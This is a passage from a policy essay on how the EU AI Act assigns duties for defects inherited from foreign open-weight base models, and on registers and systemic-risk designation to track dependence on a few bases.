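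The choice is harder when the base model is foreign. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. The AI Act applies to foreign providers that offer models in the EU. They normally have to appoint a representative there, but providers of exempt open models do not. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider, however little it changed the model. A small company could therefore take on a provider's duties for a model whose training data it has never seen.

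This rule gives companies a reason to check a base model's terms before they build on it, but it can't produce information that the foreign developer refuses to share. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but they can't correct or recall weights that are already public. Hall's article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* also treats the spread of these models as evidence that safeguards which depend on the developer have limits.

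A third position divides the duties according to who can carry them out, and it fits the evidence on inheritance best. Schnurr argues more generally that responsibility should fall on the actors best placed to manage the risk. For inherited defects, the base developer would test for common faults, publish the results, accept reports and warn the users it can reach. These duties could grow with its revenue and the number of products built on its model, so a university group would have to do little more than publish what it knows and keep a contact address. The downstream developer would test for the faults that matter in its own product after fine-tuning and after every change of base model. It would remain liable to the people its product harms, so an injured patient wouldn't have to work out which stage of training caused her injury.

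The main weakness of shared duties is that each party may assume the other has done the work. A written record of who tested each version and what they tested it for would reduce this risk. The law could also let a small company rely on a base developer's published tests for general faults, as long as the company ran its own tests for its product's specific use and had no reason to doubt the published ones.

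### Overseeing dependence on a few bases

Even if every company meets its own duties, a single fault in a base model could affect many products. Regulators would first have to know which products use which base model, but the AI Act requires registration of only some high-risk systems and doesn't require a general list of products by base model.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, offers a possible model. It requires them to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, consider whether they depend too heavily on any one supplier, and plan how to leave a supplier that supports an important function. European supervisors use the registers to identify critical suppliers, which they then oversee directly. A similar register for AI in hospitals, banks and public services could record the exact base model and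 version behind each product. After a defect report, a regulator could find the affected products in hours instead of writing to every company.

The Commission could also use its existing power to designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, even if the model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. The criteria include how many businesses and people use the model. Designation would remove an open model's exemption from documentation duties and require its provider to test for serious risks and report incidents. However, the Act presumes a high impact on the market when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and people who download weights don't have to register. The Act also defines systemic risk in terms of the most advanced models, which may exclude a popular base model that is small and older.

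Governments could also pay for alternatives. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that developers don't depend on China's. With more good base models available, companies could switch when one turned out to be defective. But funding another model trained on much the same web pages could reduce political dependence without reducing shared failures much.

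Capping any base model's market share would be premature. Nobody has measured how many deployed products rely on each base, and forcing companies onto a less reliable model could harm more people than it protected. For critical services, regulators could start by requiring only that the operator has tested a replacement base or can continue without the AI system. A hospital that could return to its earlier procedure within a day could switch off a defective tool while the developer found out whether the fault was in the base.
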